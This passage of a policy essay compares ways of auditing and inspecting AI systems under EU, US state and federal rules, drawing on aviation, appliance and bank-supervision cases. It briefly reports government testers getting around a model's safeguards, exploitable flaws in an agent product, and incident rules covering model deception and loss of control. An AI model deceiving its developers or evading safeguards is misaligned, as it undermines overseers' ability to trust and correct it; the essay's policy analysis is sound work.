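For some products, the delay will last beyond the new dates. A provider that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a type and model before the rules apply can keep selling it without an assessment as long as the design does not change significantly. A vendor that releases a hiring tool in November 2027 could therefore still be selling it years later with no declaration of conformity. Updates will bring many such systems under the rules, but vendors have a reason to describe each update as minor.

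Other changes are meant to produce more notified bodies. An organisation that wants to be approved as one under both the AI Act and a product law, such as the one on medical devices, can go through a single application and assessment if the product law provides for this. An organisation already approved under several product laws applies only once. Each organisation must also specify which technologies it can assess, from a list that includes rule-based expert systems, generative AI and agentic AI. This should make it harder for a body with expertise only in medical imaging to certify a chatbot.

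Bodies already approved under product laws may assess AI in those products if the approving authority has checked their independence and their competence for the work. They must still apply for approval under the AI Act by 28 January 2028, about six months before the rules for products begin.

Most of the Act's rules no longer apply directly to machinery, and the Commission must write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation by August 2028.

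The regulation also changes who picks the assessor for a small group of systems. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, now also supervises most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine. If one of these systems needs a third-party assessment, the provider applies to the Commission, which assigns the assessment to a notified body. The body acts on the Commission's behalf, though the provider still pays it directly, and the Commission can withdraw the assignment if the body performs badly.

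Having the Commission appoint the assessor removes half of the auditee-pays model, since the company pays but doesn't choose. Few provisions in AI law do this. It affects few systems, however, because Annex III requires third-party assessment only for some biometric systems. If an AI developer built an emotion-recognition product on its own model without fully applying the relevant standards, the Commission would appoint the assessor. The developer would still assess its own hiring tool, even if it used the same model.

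### General-purpose models

The Act has no conformity assessment for general-purpose models. Developers of the most capable ones, which the Act describes as posing systemic risk, must evaluate them and reduce the risks, but the Act does not require them to involve outsiders. That duty comes from the voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which independent experts drafted for the Commission and which was published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the Code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. The AI Office has been able to enforce the Act's duties for general-purpose models since August 2026.

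Signatories agree that qualified independent evaluators will test a model for systemic risks, in addition to the developer's own tests. There are two exceptions:

- The model is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. Roughly, this means that the developer can show that it has no greater dangerous capabilities than the earlier model and no weaker safeguards.
- The developer could not find qualified evaluators despite an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

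A developer that uses an exception has to justify it in its report to the AI Office. This is stronger than California's SB 53, which lets a company simply disclose that it used no outside evaluators. Both exceptions still depend on the developer's own account. The exception for similar models is reasonable for a small update, but a series of updates, each close to the last, could produce a model very different from the one outsiders tested. And a developer that offers poor pay, short deadlines or little access may get no good evaluators to respond to its call.

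The drafts gave external assessors a broader role. The third, published in March 2025, called for them to assess systemic risk independently, including through model evaluations. The final version asks for external model evaluations. An assessor of systemic risk could have considered whether the developer's safeguards and reasoning were adequate, whereas an evaluator measures what the model does. In Buck's terms, outsiders provide facts under the final Code, while the developer and the AI Office do the analysis.

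The Code also commits signatories to giving some outside evaluators free access to a model after release, which may reveal problems that the earlier tests missed.

### Brazil's bill

Brazil has had a similar argument over its main AI bill, PL 2338/2023. The original text required suppliers to assess and classify every system's risk before sale, and to prepare an impact assessment for high-risk systems. The regulator would have decided when outsiders had to carry out or audit the impact assessment. The version the Senate passed in December 2024 made the initial classification voluntary for most systems but kept it compulsory for general-purpose and generative AI. The dispute has been partly about who should check a company's assessment and partly about whether the company must make one. If it doesn't have to, a regulator has no signed assessment to request or hold anyone to.

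### Boeing and delegated certification

Aviation has the best-documented failure of a system in which the manufacturer does much of the certifying. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long delegated work to manufacturers because it cannot employ enough engineers to examine every part of an airliner. Selected Boeing employees acted as the FAA's authorised representatives while the company paid their salaries.

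The two 737 MAX crashes involved MCAS, a flight-control program that could push the aircraft's nose down based on a single sensor. In both crashes the sensor gave a false reading. Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond to such a fault within about four seconds. The 2020 final report on the aircraft by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure described a simulator test years earlier in which a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond and judged the result catastrophic. Several of the authorised representatives knew of the test but did not tell the FAA.

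The committee also published results from an internal Boeing survey conducted in 2016, at the height of the MAX's certification. Of the representatives who responded, 39 percent had perceived undue pressure and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. The results cover only people who chose to respond and do not measure how often pressure changed a decision, but a delegate who is afraid to report pressure can't do the most important part of the job.

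The relevance of the Boeing 737 MAX case to the AI Act is debatable. Airliners became far safer during decades in which the FAA delegated much of its certification work, so delegation can't be disastrous in general. The MAX is also only one aircraft, and investigators blamed the FAA's own oversight as well.

However, internal control under Annex VI is weaker than the American arrangement in one respect. The FAA could keep any decision for itself, and its engineers reviewed some of the work before the aircraft flew. An AI provider's staff represent only the provider, and no authority looks at the file before sale. Aviation also has crash investigators who will eventually find a bad assumption, whereas a biased hiring tool causes no crash that would prompt an investigation.

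After the MAX crashes, Congress kept delegation but passed a law in December 2020 that gave the FAA more control over who can represent it inside a manufacturer and made it an offence to interfere with those representatives' work. The FAA had already stopped letting Boeing issue the final airworthiness certificates for individual MAX aircraft, and it restored only part of that authority in 2025. A comparable reform of the AI Act would protect the employees who sign off on an assessment, without requiring outside auditors.

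### Self-declared and certified products

Some direct evidence on manufacturers' declarations comes from ordinary goods. Energy Star, the American label for efficient appliances, used to rely largely on manufacturers' own test results. In 2010 the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, invented several companies and submitted 20 fictitious products. The programme accepted 15 of them, including a petrol-powered alarm clock. The programme's managers then began requiring tests at accredited laboratories and third-party certification.

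Yet shortly before, the inspector general of the Environmental Protection Agency had tested 60 real Energy Star products, and nearly all met the standard. Both offices are public bodies that gain nothing from selling certificates, and their findings are consistent. Established manufacturers mostly reported energy use truthfully, and any competitor could check their figures with a meter, but the system had almost no defence against somebody who lied.

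In the mid-2010s, the International Federation of Inspection Agencies, then a trade body for testing and certification companies, paid for surveys of small household appliances. It reported safety-critical faults in about 17 percent of products that manufacturers had declared safe themselves, and in fewer than 1 percent of those with third-party certificates. The federation had an interest in this result because its members sell such certificates. Even if the laboratories tested every product fairly, careful manufacturers may be more likely to pay for certification, which would explain some of the difference. That is unlikely to explain all of such a large gap, but the gap can't be attributed to certification alone.

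Applying this to AI takes some caution. Competitors and customers can't easily measure a hidden fault in a hiring tool, so it is more like a bad assumption in a flight-control program than an exaggerated efficiency rating on a refrigerator. Honest error is therefore a bigger concern for AI than for refrigerators.

Self-declaration also shifts costs to regulators. The European Commission asked the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration to accept suppliers' declarations for electrical equipment in workplaces instead of certificates from private laboratories. The agency declined in 2010. It had estimated that policing the declarations would cost hundreds of millions of dollars a year, compared with about $1 million for supervising the laboratories.

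## Inspection by the regulator

When companies certify themselves, most of the remaining protection comes from a regulator that can check their work afterwards. Some critics of private audits, such as the AI Now Institute, would rather have public authorities investigate.

If a company refuses to give an auditor a document, the auditor can only complain, write an unfavourable report or resign. A regulator with the right powers can fine the company until it hands the document over. The regulator also doesn't depend on the company for its next contract, and it answers to elected politicians, who can demand to know why it missed something.

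American car safety already works roughly this way. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (Associated Press, via ABC News, 2026) describes how a federal agency crashes cars into walls, publishes the results and sets national standards. AI regulators so far have only some of these responsibilities.

### What New York will collect

The least intrusive kind of inspection is reading what companies send in. New York's new oversight office will do this from 1 January 2027, when the RAISE Act takes effect. The office is part of the state's Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers.

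Every three months, each large frontier developer must send the office a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from using its models internally, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). These summaries are confidential. They cover internal use, which the European AI Act largely leaves out because it does not apply to research, testing and development before a product goes on the market. But the company writes both the assessment and the summary, so the office will learn only about risks that the company looked for.

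Incident reports are harder for a company to shape, because events determine when it must file one. New York gives a developer 72 hours to report, starting when it has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that members of the public can report incidents too. But the definition of an incident is narrow, as it is in California. Theft of a model or loss of control over it counts only if somebody is hurt or killed. A model's deception of its developer counts even if nobody is hurt, provided it shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

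A developer that removes secrets from its public report on a model must justify the redactions and keep the full text for five years. The office can also write rules that require more reporting, including after an incident. It can fine a developer $1,000 a day for operating without a current disclosure statement, which mostly identifies the company and its owners. The powers that the two law firms describe do not include testing a model or entering a developer's premises, so the office will begin by collecting documents from companies, though its rulemaking power may let it do more later.

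### What European authorities can demand

The AI Act gives regulators much stronger powers. National market surveillance authorities will check most high-risk systems. If a bank uses AI in its financial services, the authority is normally the bank's existing financial supervisor.

The text of the Act published by Osborne Clarke gives the AI Office two ways to ask for documents about the systems it supervises, such as those that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The first is a simple request, which a company may decline, though any answer it gives must be correct. The second is a formal decision, which the company must comply with, and the AI Office can impose penalties of up to 5 percent of average daily turnover for each day of delay. For a company with an annual turnover of €10 billion, that is up to about €1.4 million a day.

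Under Article 74, market surveillance authorities get full access to the documentation of a high-risk system and to the data used to train, validate and test it. They can get the source code only if they need it to assess compliance and have exhausted other tests and checks, or found them insufficient. This restriction protects the company's most sensitive material and usually does little to hinder inspectors, because they can learn much more about a machine-learning system's behaviour from its data and test results than from its code.

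Authorities can also test systems themselves. A public body that protects fundamental rights, such as an equality commission, can ask the market surveillance authority to organise tests if the documents do not show whether a system has broken the law. For general-purpose models, Article 92 lets the AI Office run its own evaluation in two situations:

- The documents it has obtained are not enough to judge whether the developer is complying with the Act.
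- It wants to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts.

The AI Office can demand access to a model through its programming interface or other technical means, and can ask for source code. It may appoint outside experts to evaluate the model. If the evaluation raises serious concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk, and can also restrict or withdraw the model.

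On-site inspection is the most intrusive power. The 2026 amendments allow the AI Office to inspect the premises of companies whose AI systems it supervises. If national law requires a court to approve the inspection, the judge checks that it is not arbitrary or excessive but cannot question whether it is necessary. National authorities have similar powers under the EU's general product-safety rules, which also let them buy products under a false identity and take them apart.

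Officials' power to enter premises does not cover general-purpose models themselves. If a developer built a hiring tool on its own model, officials could visit its offices to inspect the tool, but they would have to rely on documents and technical access to examine the underlying model. This gap is significant because some of the most important facts about a frontier developer, such as how well it guards its models or whether staff feel able to report problems, are easier to learn in person.

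In the earlier example of the hiring tool with a 5 percent error rate, these powers would let an authority find what the advertisement left out. A rejected applicant could ask the employer to explain what part the software had played and then complain to the authority. The authority could obtain all the vendor's tests, calculate the error rates by sex if the data allowed, and give the vendor at most 15 working days to fix the tool or withdraw it. If the investigation stalled because the tool ran on another company's model, the AI Office would have to provide, within 30 days, any information it considered relevant. But somebody has to suspect a problem first. The rules for hiring tools also don't apply yet, so no authority has used these powers on one.

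Public inspection can include private auditors. The AI Office may appoint external auditors to help it monitor the systems it supervises. The audited company would not choose them, and would pay for them only if the AI Office found a breach and recovered its expenses.

### Government testing by agreement

Britain and the United States set up public institutes to test advanced models but gave them no legal power to demand access. The US body reached its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, and that November it completed its first joint evaluation with the British institute, of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to a timeline on the EA Crux Project wiki. In May 2026, the US body announced agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI and said it had renegotiated the older ones, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*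 (2026).

OpenAI reported in September 2025 that testers at the American institute had discovered two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. An intruder who combined them with another attack could have taken control of the computer systems the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. The discovery is good evidence that public testers can be skilled enough to find problems that a leading developer has missed.

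In the joint evaluation of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the testers got around the model's built-in safeguards in most cases. Safeguards on competing models had similar weaknesses. The testers evaluated the model before its release but had no authority to delay it, and they published this result about a month after Anthropic released the model. The evaluation does not show what happens when a developer disagrees with the testers.

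### The executive order of June 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, creating a voluntary way for the federal government to examine models before release. According to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), he had rejected a stronger draft on 21 May, hours before he was due to sign it, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns.

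The order's text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up the following process:

1. Federal agencies develop a classified benchmark of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks and related tasks.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
3. A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
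4. The government and the developer together choose those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

The order bars the use of this process to create a mandatory licence or approval, and it gives the government no power to stop a release if a model does badly in the tests. The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so a model could pass without anyone checking whether it would help someone make a biological weapon.

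A developer can work out for itself whether California's or New York's law covers its model, because both use a published computing threshold, but it has to ask the government whether the order does. Hecht, Barron and Teo (2026), in *AI: The Washington Report*, point out that the federal and state definitions may interact, but nobody outside government can compare them while the benchmark is classified.

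Little is known about how agencies have applied the order. In late July, it was still unclear how the reviews would work and whether they would really be voluntary (Hess, 2026, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*). Officials finished the framework by the 1 August deadline, but the White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). Outsiders therefore cannot tell which models, if any, the government has reviewed under it, or whether a review has changed a release.

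Keeping the test questions secret makes sense, since developers could train their models on them, but hiding the procedure is harder to justify. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) also objects that the NSA director helps set the standard and then decides which models meet it, with nobody outside to catch mistakes. It proposes, in effect, an independent audit of the public inspector. Federally funded research centres, which do not depend on AI developers for money, would check the assessments, and government agencies would keep the final decision.

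The White House accord of September 2026 went back to using private auditors, but the December deadlines do not include one for completing the audits, as Stan noted.

### What closer supervision does to banks

Banks offer better evidence on public inspection than AI does, because supervisors have examined them closely for decades. In the United States, the largest banks have dedicated teams of examiners, who have often worked from offices inside the bank. The examiners read internal reports, meet managers and press them to fix weaknesses before the bank breaks any rule.

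It is hard to measure whether inspection works. Supervisors spend the most time on large, complex and risky banks, so a simple comparison could make it look as though supervision caused the risk. In *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (2016), Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, looked for differences in supervisors' attention that did not come from the banks' own riskiness.

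Hirtle and colleagues made use of the Federal Reserve's division of the country into 12 districts. Using data on how supervisors spent their time, they showed that the largest banks in each district received more attention than their size, complexity and risk would explain. For example, a medium-sized bank might rank near the top of a district with few big banks, while an almost identical bank in New York would rank far below the largest banks there. They matched top-ranked banks with similar banks that ranked lower in their own districts, and compared how the two groups performed.

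The banks that supervisors gave more attention had less risky loans and more stable results, and they suffered less when the industry did badly. They did not grow more slowly or make lower profits. This is fairly strong evidence that close supervision can reduce risk without the heavy costs that opponents often predict.

The main weakness is that districts differ in other ways. A top-ranked bank may have a different local economy or standing with customers from its match in another district, and matching cannot remove every such difference. The study also compares more supervision with less in an industry that already had capital rules, reporting standards and trained examiners. An AI regulator would begin with almost none of these, so it might achieve much less in its first years. Regular contact with management is the part most likely to carry over to AI, because it does not depend on having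 a precise rule for every risk.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank failed on 10 March 2023, although its examiners had seen many of its problems. Customers withdrew $42 billion on 9 March and tried to withdraw another $100 billion the next day. The bank had put much of its money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose.

The Federal Reserve published a review of its own supervision seven weeks later. In 2020, 2021 and 2022, examiners had noticed weaknesses in how the bank managed interest-rate risk, but they did not issue a formal finding on them until November 2022. When the bank failed, it had 31 open findings, about three times the average for similar banks. Supervisors had started preparing an enforcement agreement in the summer of 2022 but had not finished it.

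The bank's rapid growth caused part of the delay. In 2021 a new team took over because the bank had become large enough for stricter supervision, and that team did not issue its first ratings until August 2022. The review also blamed weaker rules after a 2018 law and a change in supervisory culture that made staff feel they needed more evidence before acting.

The main problem was that the examiners acted too slowly, even though they could see the bank's books and had the legal power to intervene. A slow process of findings and follow-up letters is even less suitable for an AI developer, which can change its products in weeks and grow faster than almost any bank.

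Fixed deadlines would help somewhat. The AI Act allows at most 15 working days to correct a fault, but the period begins only once an authority has concluded that a system breaks the rules. American law also requires bank regulators to act when a bank's capital falls below set levels. That rule did not help in this case, because the bank's reported capital stayed above the minimum while its bonds lost value. An automatic trigger works only if it is based on the right measure, and AI regulators do not yet have agreed measures of danger.

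### Money and staff

The American testing centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is allocated $10 million a year, ABC News reported in November 2026. Its British counterpart's budget is about eight times as large, or roughly $80 million. Brundage and colleagues put the price of a moderately thorough audit at $1 million or more, so the American centre could afford at most ten a year if it spent its whole budget on them.

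In 2025 the European AI Office had about 125 staff, but they also worked on research funding and industrial policy. New York's office will charge large frontier developers for its costs, which protects it from budget cuts by legislators who dislike regulation.

Even a well-funded agency would struggle to match what AI companies pay. Most American federal employees cannot earn more than about $200,000 a year, and leading AI companies offer experienced researchers several times that. Congress has long allowed the main bank regulators to set their own pay scales, and could let an AI regulator do the same. Its inspectors would still earn less than they could at a developer. But NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* describes a team of scientists skilled in machine learning and cybersecurity, so some specialists will accept lower pay for this work. Recruiting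 enough of them to supervise several companies continuously would be harder.

### Political control

A regulator is accountable to elected politicians, which also lets them put pressure on it. This arrangement can be unstable, as it was at the American testing centre, where a director was hired and fired within days in April 2026 and the replacement resigned after a few months. The centre then stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and by August members of Congress were asking why.

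In October, the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, gave the official reason as poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Critics told the Associated Press they feared the White House might alter or play down findings to please the industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Both could happen, and without published reports, outsiders would find it hard to tell whether officials had softened a finding.

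Support for a more secure agency crosses party lines. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, called on Congress in *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (2026) to increase the centre's funding and protect its work from political turnover. Hecht and colleagues note that the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan House draft, would establish the centre in law. A fixed term for the director and a duty to publish would do more to protect the centre's findings, since a president can still pressure an agency established by law.

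### Capture

A regulator is captured when it begins to serve the industry it is supposed to control. This can happen without bribery, because inspectors depend on a company's staff for information, come to share their view of what is normal, and may hope to work there. In 2009 the New York Fed commissioned a review from David Beim, a Columbia University professor, which found that its bank supervisors were often too deferential to the banks. Examiners who work inside a bank are especially at risk of capture, and public inspectors stationed inside AI companies would be too.

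Some regulators also have a financial reason to keep the firms they supervise. Before the 2008 financial crisis, American savings banks could switch regulators by changing their legal form, and the regulators relied on fees from the banks they supervised. Washington Mutual provided 12 to 15 percent of the revenue of its regulator, the Office of Thrift Supervision. A Senate investigation later found that the office's examiners had identified more than 500 serious deficiencies at the bank over five years, but that the office had failed to make the bank correct them. The bank collapsed in September 2008, and Congress later abolished the office.

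New York's fees carry less of this risk, because developers cannot pick a different regulator for their business in the state. But officials in a state that depends on AI companies for jobs and tax revenue may still hesitate to offend them. Rotating inspectors regularly would weaken personal ties, but it would also move inspectors just as they have learned how a company works.

### Leaks and secrecy

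An agency that collects secrets from every developer becomes an attractive target. In 2016, hackers broke into the US Securities and Exchange Commission's filing system and stole companies' unpublished financial results, which traders used to make at least $4.1 million. Test results that show how to get around a model's safeguards, or a copy of the model itself, could do much more harm if stolen.

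Article 78 of the AI Act requires authorities to request only data that is strictly necessary, protect it, and delete it when they no longer need it. If a police force has built its own high-risk system, the technical documentation stays on police premises, where inspectors with security clearance can read it. AI regulators could similarly examine developers' most dangerous material at the company and take away only their conclusions. New York must also limit access to the risk summaries it receives.

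These precautions weaken accountability. Bank examiners' findings are confidential, so Silicon Valley Bank's depositors did not know that 31 were still open at the bank. New York's office will publish only anonymised, combined information about incidents, starting in 2028, and must leave out trade secrets. The AI Office, by contrast, must publish its decisions against companies whose AI systems it supervises, including their names and any penalties. Such a rule lets the public see how a regulator acted on a problem without revealing the company's secrets, but it does not expose problems the regulator knew about and did not act on.

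## Licensed private verifiers and market incentives

Some proposals fall between state inspection and audits that companies arrange themselves. Under these proposals, the state decides what AI systems must achieve and approves private verifiers to check them. Most current versions make hiring a verifier voluntary but give developers that do so an advantage, such as protection in court. Legislators may add a mandate later.

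### Regulatory markets

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) contains the fullest version of the idea, which the pair first published in 2019. Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University. Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, one of the companies that such a system would regulate.

They start from two problems. Governments are too slow and lack the technical skill to write detailed rules for AI. But if governments leave the details to industry, unelected people end up deciding questions of value, such as what counts as discrimination. Hadfield and Clark would have governments choose the goals and private firms work out how to meet them:

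1. The government sets an outcome. It can be a number, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, or a principle, such as no unjustified discrimination in hiring.
2. Private regulators apply for licences by showing that their methods achieve the outcome, and the government licenses several of them.
3. Every company in the market must hire a licensed regulator, but can choose which one and can switch.
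4. The government keeps measuring the results. It can restrict, suspend or revoke the licence of a regulator whose clients do badly.

Besides auditing, these private regulators could write rules for their clients, monitor them continuously and, with the government's authorisation, fine them. They would compete on cost and efficiency but not on strictness, because the licence would require them all to achieve the same outcome. Hadfield and Clark hope the prospect of profit would draw engineers and investors into building tools to check AI. The government would also have fewer firms to watch, perhaps five or ten regulators instead of 1,000 AI companies.

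The system could also work across borders. A company selling facial recognition could hire one regulator licensed in several countries, and each country would still decide for itself whose methods to trust.

In this model, companies must hire a regulator. Voluntary schemes drop the third step, which weakens the fourth. A company whose regulator loses its licence must find another under a mandate, but can go without one under a voluntary scheme.

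The fourth step also depends on countable outcomes. Car crashes are common enough to show fairly quickly that a regulator is too lax, but catastrophes are too rare. If a lax verifier has five clients, each with a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster in a given year, the government would wait about 20 years, on average, for the first disaster to reveal the problem.

Hadfield and Clark avoid this difficulty in their own example for frontier models. A government expert group would judge whether a firm's red-teaming gives "high confidence" that a model would not help terrorists make biological weapons. That is sensible, but the licence would then depend on an opinion about the firm's methods instead of a measured outcome, and the government would need its own experts to form that opinion. Hadfield and Clark accept that their system reduces but does not remove the government's need for money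 and technical staff.

They also admit that competition among regulators may fail if only two or three companies develop a type of AI, because so few clients cannot support several regulators. Frontier AI is already close to that point. Hiring software suits this approach much better because it has many vendors.

### How SB 813 lost its legal defence

California's SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, began as a bill on how long occupational therapists must keep their records. In March 2025 McNerney replaced the text with a scheme for private AI verifiers, then called multistakeholder regulatory organisations. The bill changed greatly before Governor Newsom signed it:

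| Version | Who approves verifiers | Who sets the standards | What a developer gains in court |
|---|---|---|---|
| **March 2025** | Attorney General | Each verifier, in a plan the Attorney General cannot modify | A defence against claims for injury or property damage, unless the misconduct was intentional |
| **Amendments of April 2025** | Attorney General | Each verifier, within minimum rules set by the Attorney General | A presumption that it took due care, which the injured person can rebut |
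| **July 2026** | A state agency | A new state commission | The audit is relevant evidence but does not settle the case |
| **Signed in September 2026** | Government Operations Agency | Nobody in particular; the agency must consider existing standards | The same as in July 2026 |

The first version of the bill offered a strong incentive, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) called near total immunity. It gave the example of a company that buys certified software for its self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems, and sends the cars out anyway. If one of the cars killed a pedestrian, the family could not successfully sue the company or the developer, because neither had intended the death.

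The committee also expected verifiers to lower their standards to win clients. The only penalty for a careless verifier was losing its approval, and the committee doubted that the Attorney General could monitor verifiers closely. Applicants would also have audited their own independence from the industry. The bill's sponsor, an organisation called Fathom, hoped to become a verifier and thought only a handful of bodies would qualify.

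The Consumer Attorneys of California argued that the defence was unnecessary because courts already decide whether a company acted reasonably, and a company that had met a good verifier's standards could tell the court so. This is a strong objection, because without the defence a careful developer would still have most of its benefit, losing it only when the verifier's standards were poor.

Three trade associations, the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress, also opposed the bill despite its offer of legal protection. The Chamber of Commerce complained that the bill's terms were vague and that it excluded industry from the verifiers, while TechNet wanted California to rely on international standards bodies. Individual developers might still have used the defence if it had become law.

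By mid-2026 the bill no longer included the legal presumption, and it would have created a state commission to write two sets of standards. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), ordinary auditors would have checked systems against a minimum standard based on state law, while approved verifiers would have checked whether a system substantially exceeded that minimum. This was closer to Hadfield and Clark's plan, because a public body would have defined what counted as good enough. The Chamber of Commerce objected that seven commissioners could not know enough about every use of AI, from health care to transport. The final text has neither the commission nor the two standards.

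### What the two Californian laws create

Newsom signed SB 813 and Bauer-Kahan's AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. SB 813 covers a select group of verifiers, while AB 1405 covers anyone who sells audits of compliance with state law.

SB 813 takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Senator Jerry McNerney's office. The Government Operations Agency then has until 1 January 2028 to decide how auditors can qualify as independent verification organisations. The law, as published in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), requires the agency to consider whether an applicant can assess the risks of AI systems, has enough technical staff, manages its conflicts of interest and is free from control by the company it assesses. That company may pay the verifier at market rates, but the payment cannot depend on the result.

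The agency must also write procedures for suspending a verifier or ending its approval. The grounds it must consider include misleading reports, conflicts of interest, poor records and weak cybersecurity. Harm caused by a system the verifier had approved was a ground for revocation in the first version but is not on this list. The signed law therefore lacks the central feature of a regulatory market, which is that verifiers lose their licences when outcomes are poor. The agency could probably add such a ground itself, since the list is a minimum.

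AB 1405 requires the same agency to open a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), this means an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. A firm that checks whether a developer follows its SB 53 safety framework would probably have to register, but one that only tests how well a model can write malicious software probably would not.

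California's registry of AI auditors is closer to a directory with rules of conduct than to a licence. To register, an auditor pays a fee and submits its contact details, any certifications it holds, the laws it audits against, a description of up to 500 words and an account of its methods. The law does not require an examination to use the title "AI auditor", and the registry must state that a listing is not an endorsement by California.

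The rules of conduct are fairly detailed:

- An auditor cannot take a job if it has a financial, business or employment interest that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. A reasonable fee for the audit does not count as one.
- It cannot audit anything that it materially designed, developed or operated for the client.
- It cannot assign a person who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the client with material responsibility for the subject of the audit.
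- A person working on an audit cannot seek or accept a job with the client until the audit is over.

An earlier version of the last rule, described in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), made auditors wait 12 months after an audit before working for the client. The signed law lets them join the client the next day, so an auditor who hopes for a job there still has a reason to be lenient.

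Licensed accountants must register too, but they satisfy the law's rules on reports and independence by following their profession's standards, and the state's accountancy board investigates complaints against them. These provisions make it easy for the large accounting firms to enter the market. The agency investigates complaints against other auditors and can remove an offender from the registry or refer the case to the Attorney General.

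Each audit report must describe any material gaps in the auditor's access or evidence. This rule is useful because it stops auditors from presenting a narrow check as a thorough one. However, the auditor is only required to give the report to the client, and the law does not require anyone to publish it.

Neither law requires developers to undergo an audit, and SB 813 is explicit about this. Fox-Sowell refers to the state's "new audit requirements", but these apply only to auditors.

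The two laws may still make later audit mandates easier to pass. Trade associations had opposed AB 1405 partly because auditors lacked common standards and faced no professional discipline. The Assembly committee took this as a sign that the main obstacle to mandatory audits was the lack of a framework for auditors, not a lack of interest in audits. By July 2026, audit clauses had also disappeared from California bills on health-care AI and companion chatbots. Once the registry opens, opponents of the next audit bill will find it harder to argue that nobody regulates the auditors.

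### Virginia, Britain and Congress

Virginia's HB 797 is more cautious and orders only the study mentioned earlier. The study should first address whether objective measures of AI risk exist, because a state cannot revoke a licence for poor outcomes it cannot measure. Ohio legislators have proposed a verifier scheme and Connecticut has a pilot programme. TechNet complains that developers could face a different definition of best practice in each state.

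The British government's 2025 roadmap for third-party assurance aims to improve the profession but gives no one a legal reason to hire an auditor. The government considered certifying individual practitioners, certifying their methods, and accrediting whole firms. It chose to start with practitioners because the other two options need technical standards that are not yet mature. A consortium is to draw up a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework, and an £11 million fund is to support new assurance methods. This should help customers who already want a good auditor, but it does little about developers who want no auditor or a lenient one.

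Of the proposals in the US Congress, the Great American AI Act is the closest to a regulatory market. Under the June 2026 draft, a federal centre would license verifiers, set rules on their conflicts of interest and suspend or revoke their licences if they broke the act's requirements. Large frontier developers would have to hire a licensed verifier twice a year. The verifier would judge both whether the developer's safety policies were adequate and whether the developer followed them, which is more than Illinois's SB 315 requires of auditors.

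In June 2026, Anthropic published a policy framework that would require developers to engage an outside evaluator with no financial interest in them, but would not require the evaluator to have a licence. The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report and the most capable models, and would publish a review. Anthropic suggested only that governments explore a licensing system, along with public or pooled funding for evaluators.

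In October, Politico published a bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would not require evaluators to have a licence. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026) that safety advocates thought the bill too weak. Without a licence requirement, small specialist evaluators could start work at once, which is an advantage while skilled evaluators are scarce. But if the developer also chooses its evaluator, a bad evaluator risks little more than its reputation. Clark himself, in his article with Hadfield, treats the threat of losing a licence as essential.

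### Legal defences

A legal defence for verified companies, often called a safe harbour, can be worth a lot of money. Suppose a developer has a 40 percent chance of losing a $50 million claim, for an expected loss of $20 million. The defence in the first version of SB 813 would have removed nearly all of that loss. A presumption of due care that cut the chance of losing to 30 percent would save $5 million. Either saving is well above the $1 million or more that Brundage and colleagues estimate a moderately thorough audit would cost.

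A developer saves the same amount whether its verifier is strict or lenient, so it has a strong incentive to pick the one most likely to approve its product. If a poor choice of verifier leads to injuries, the injured people bear the losses, even though they had no say in the choice.

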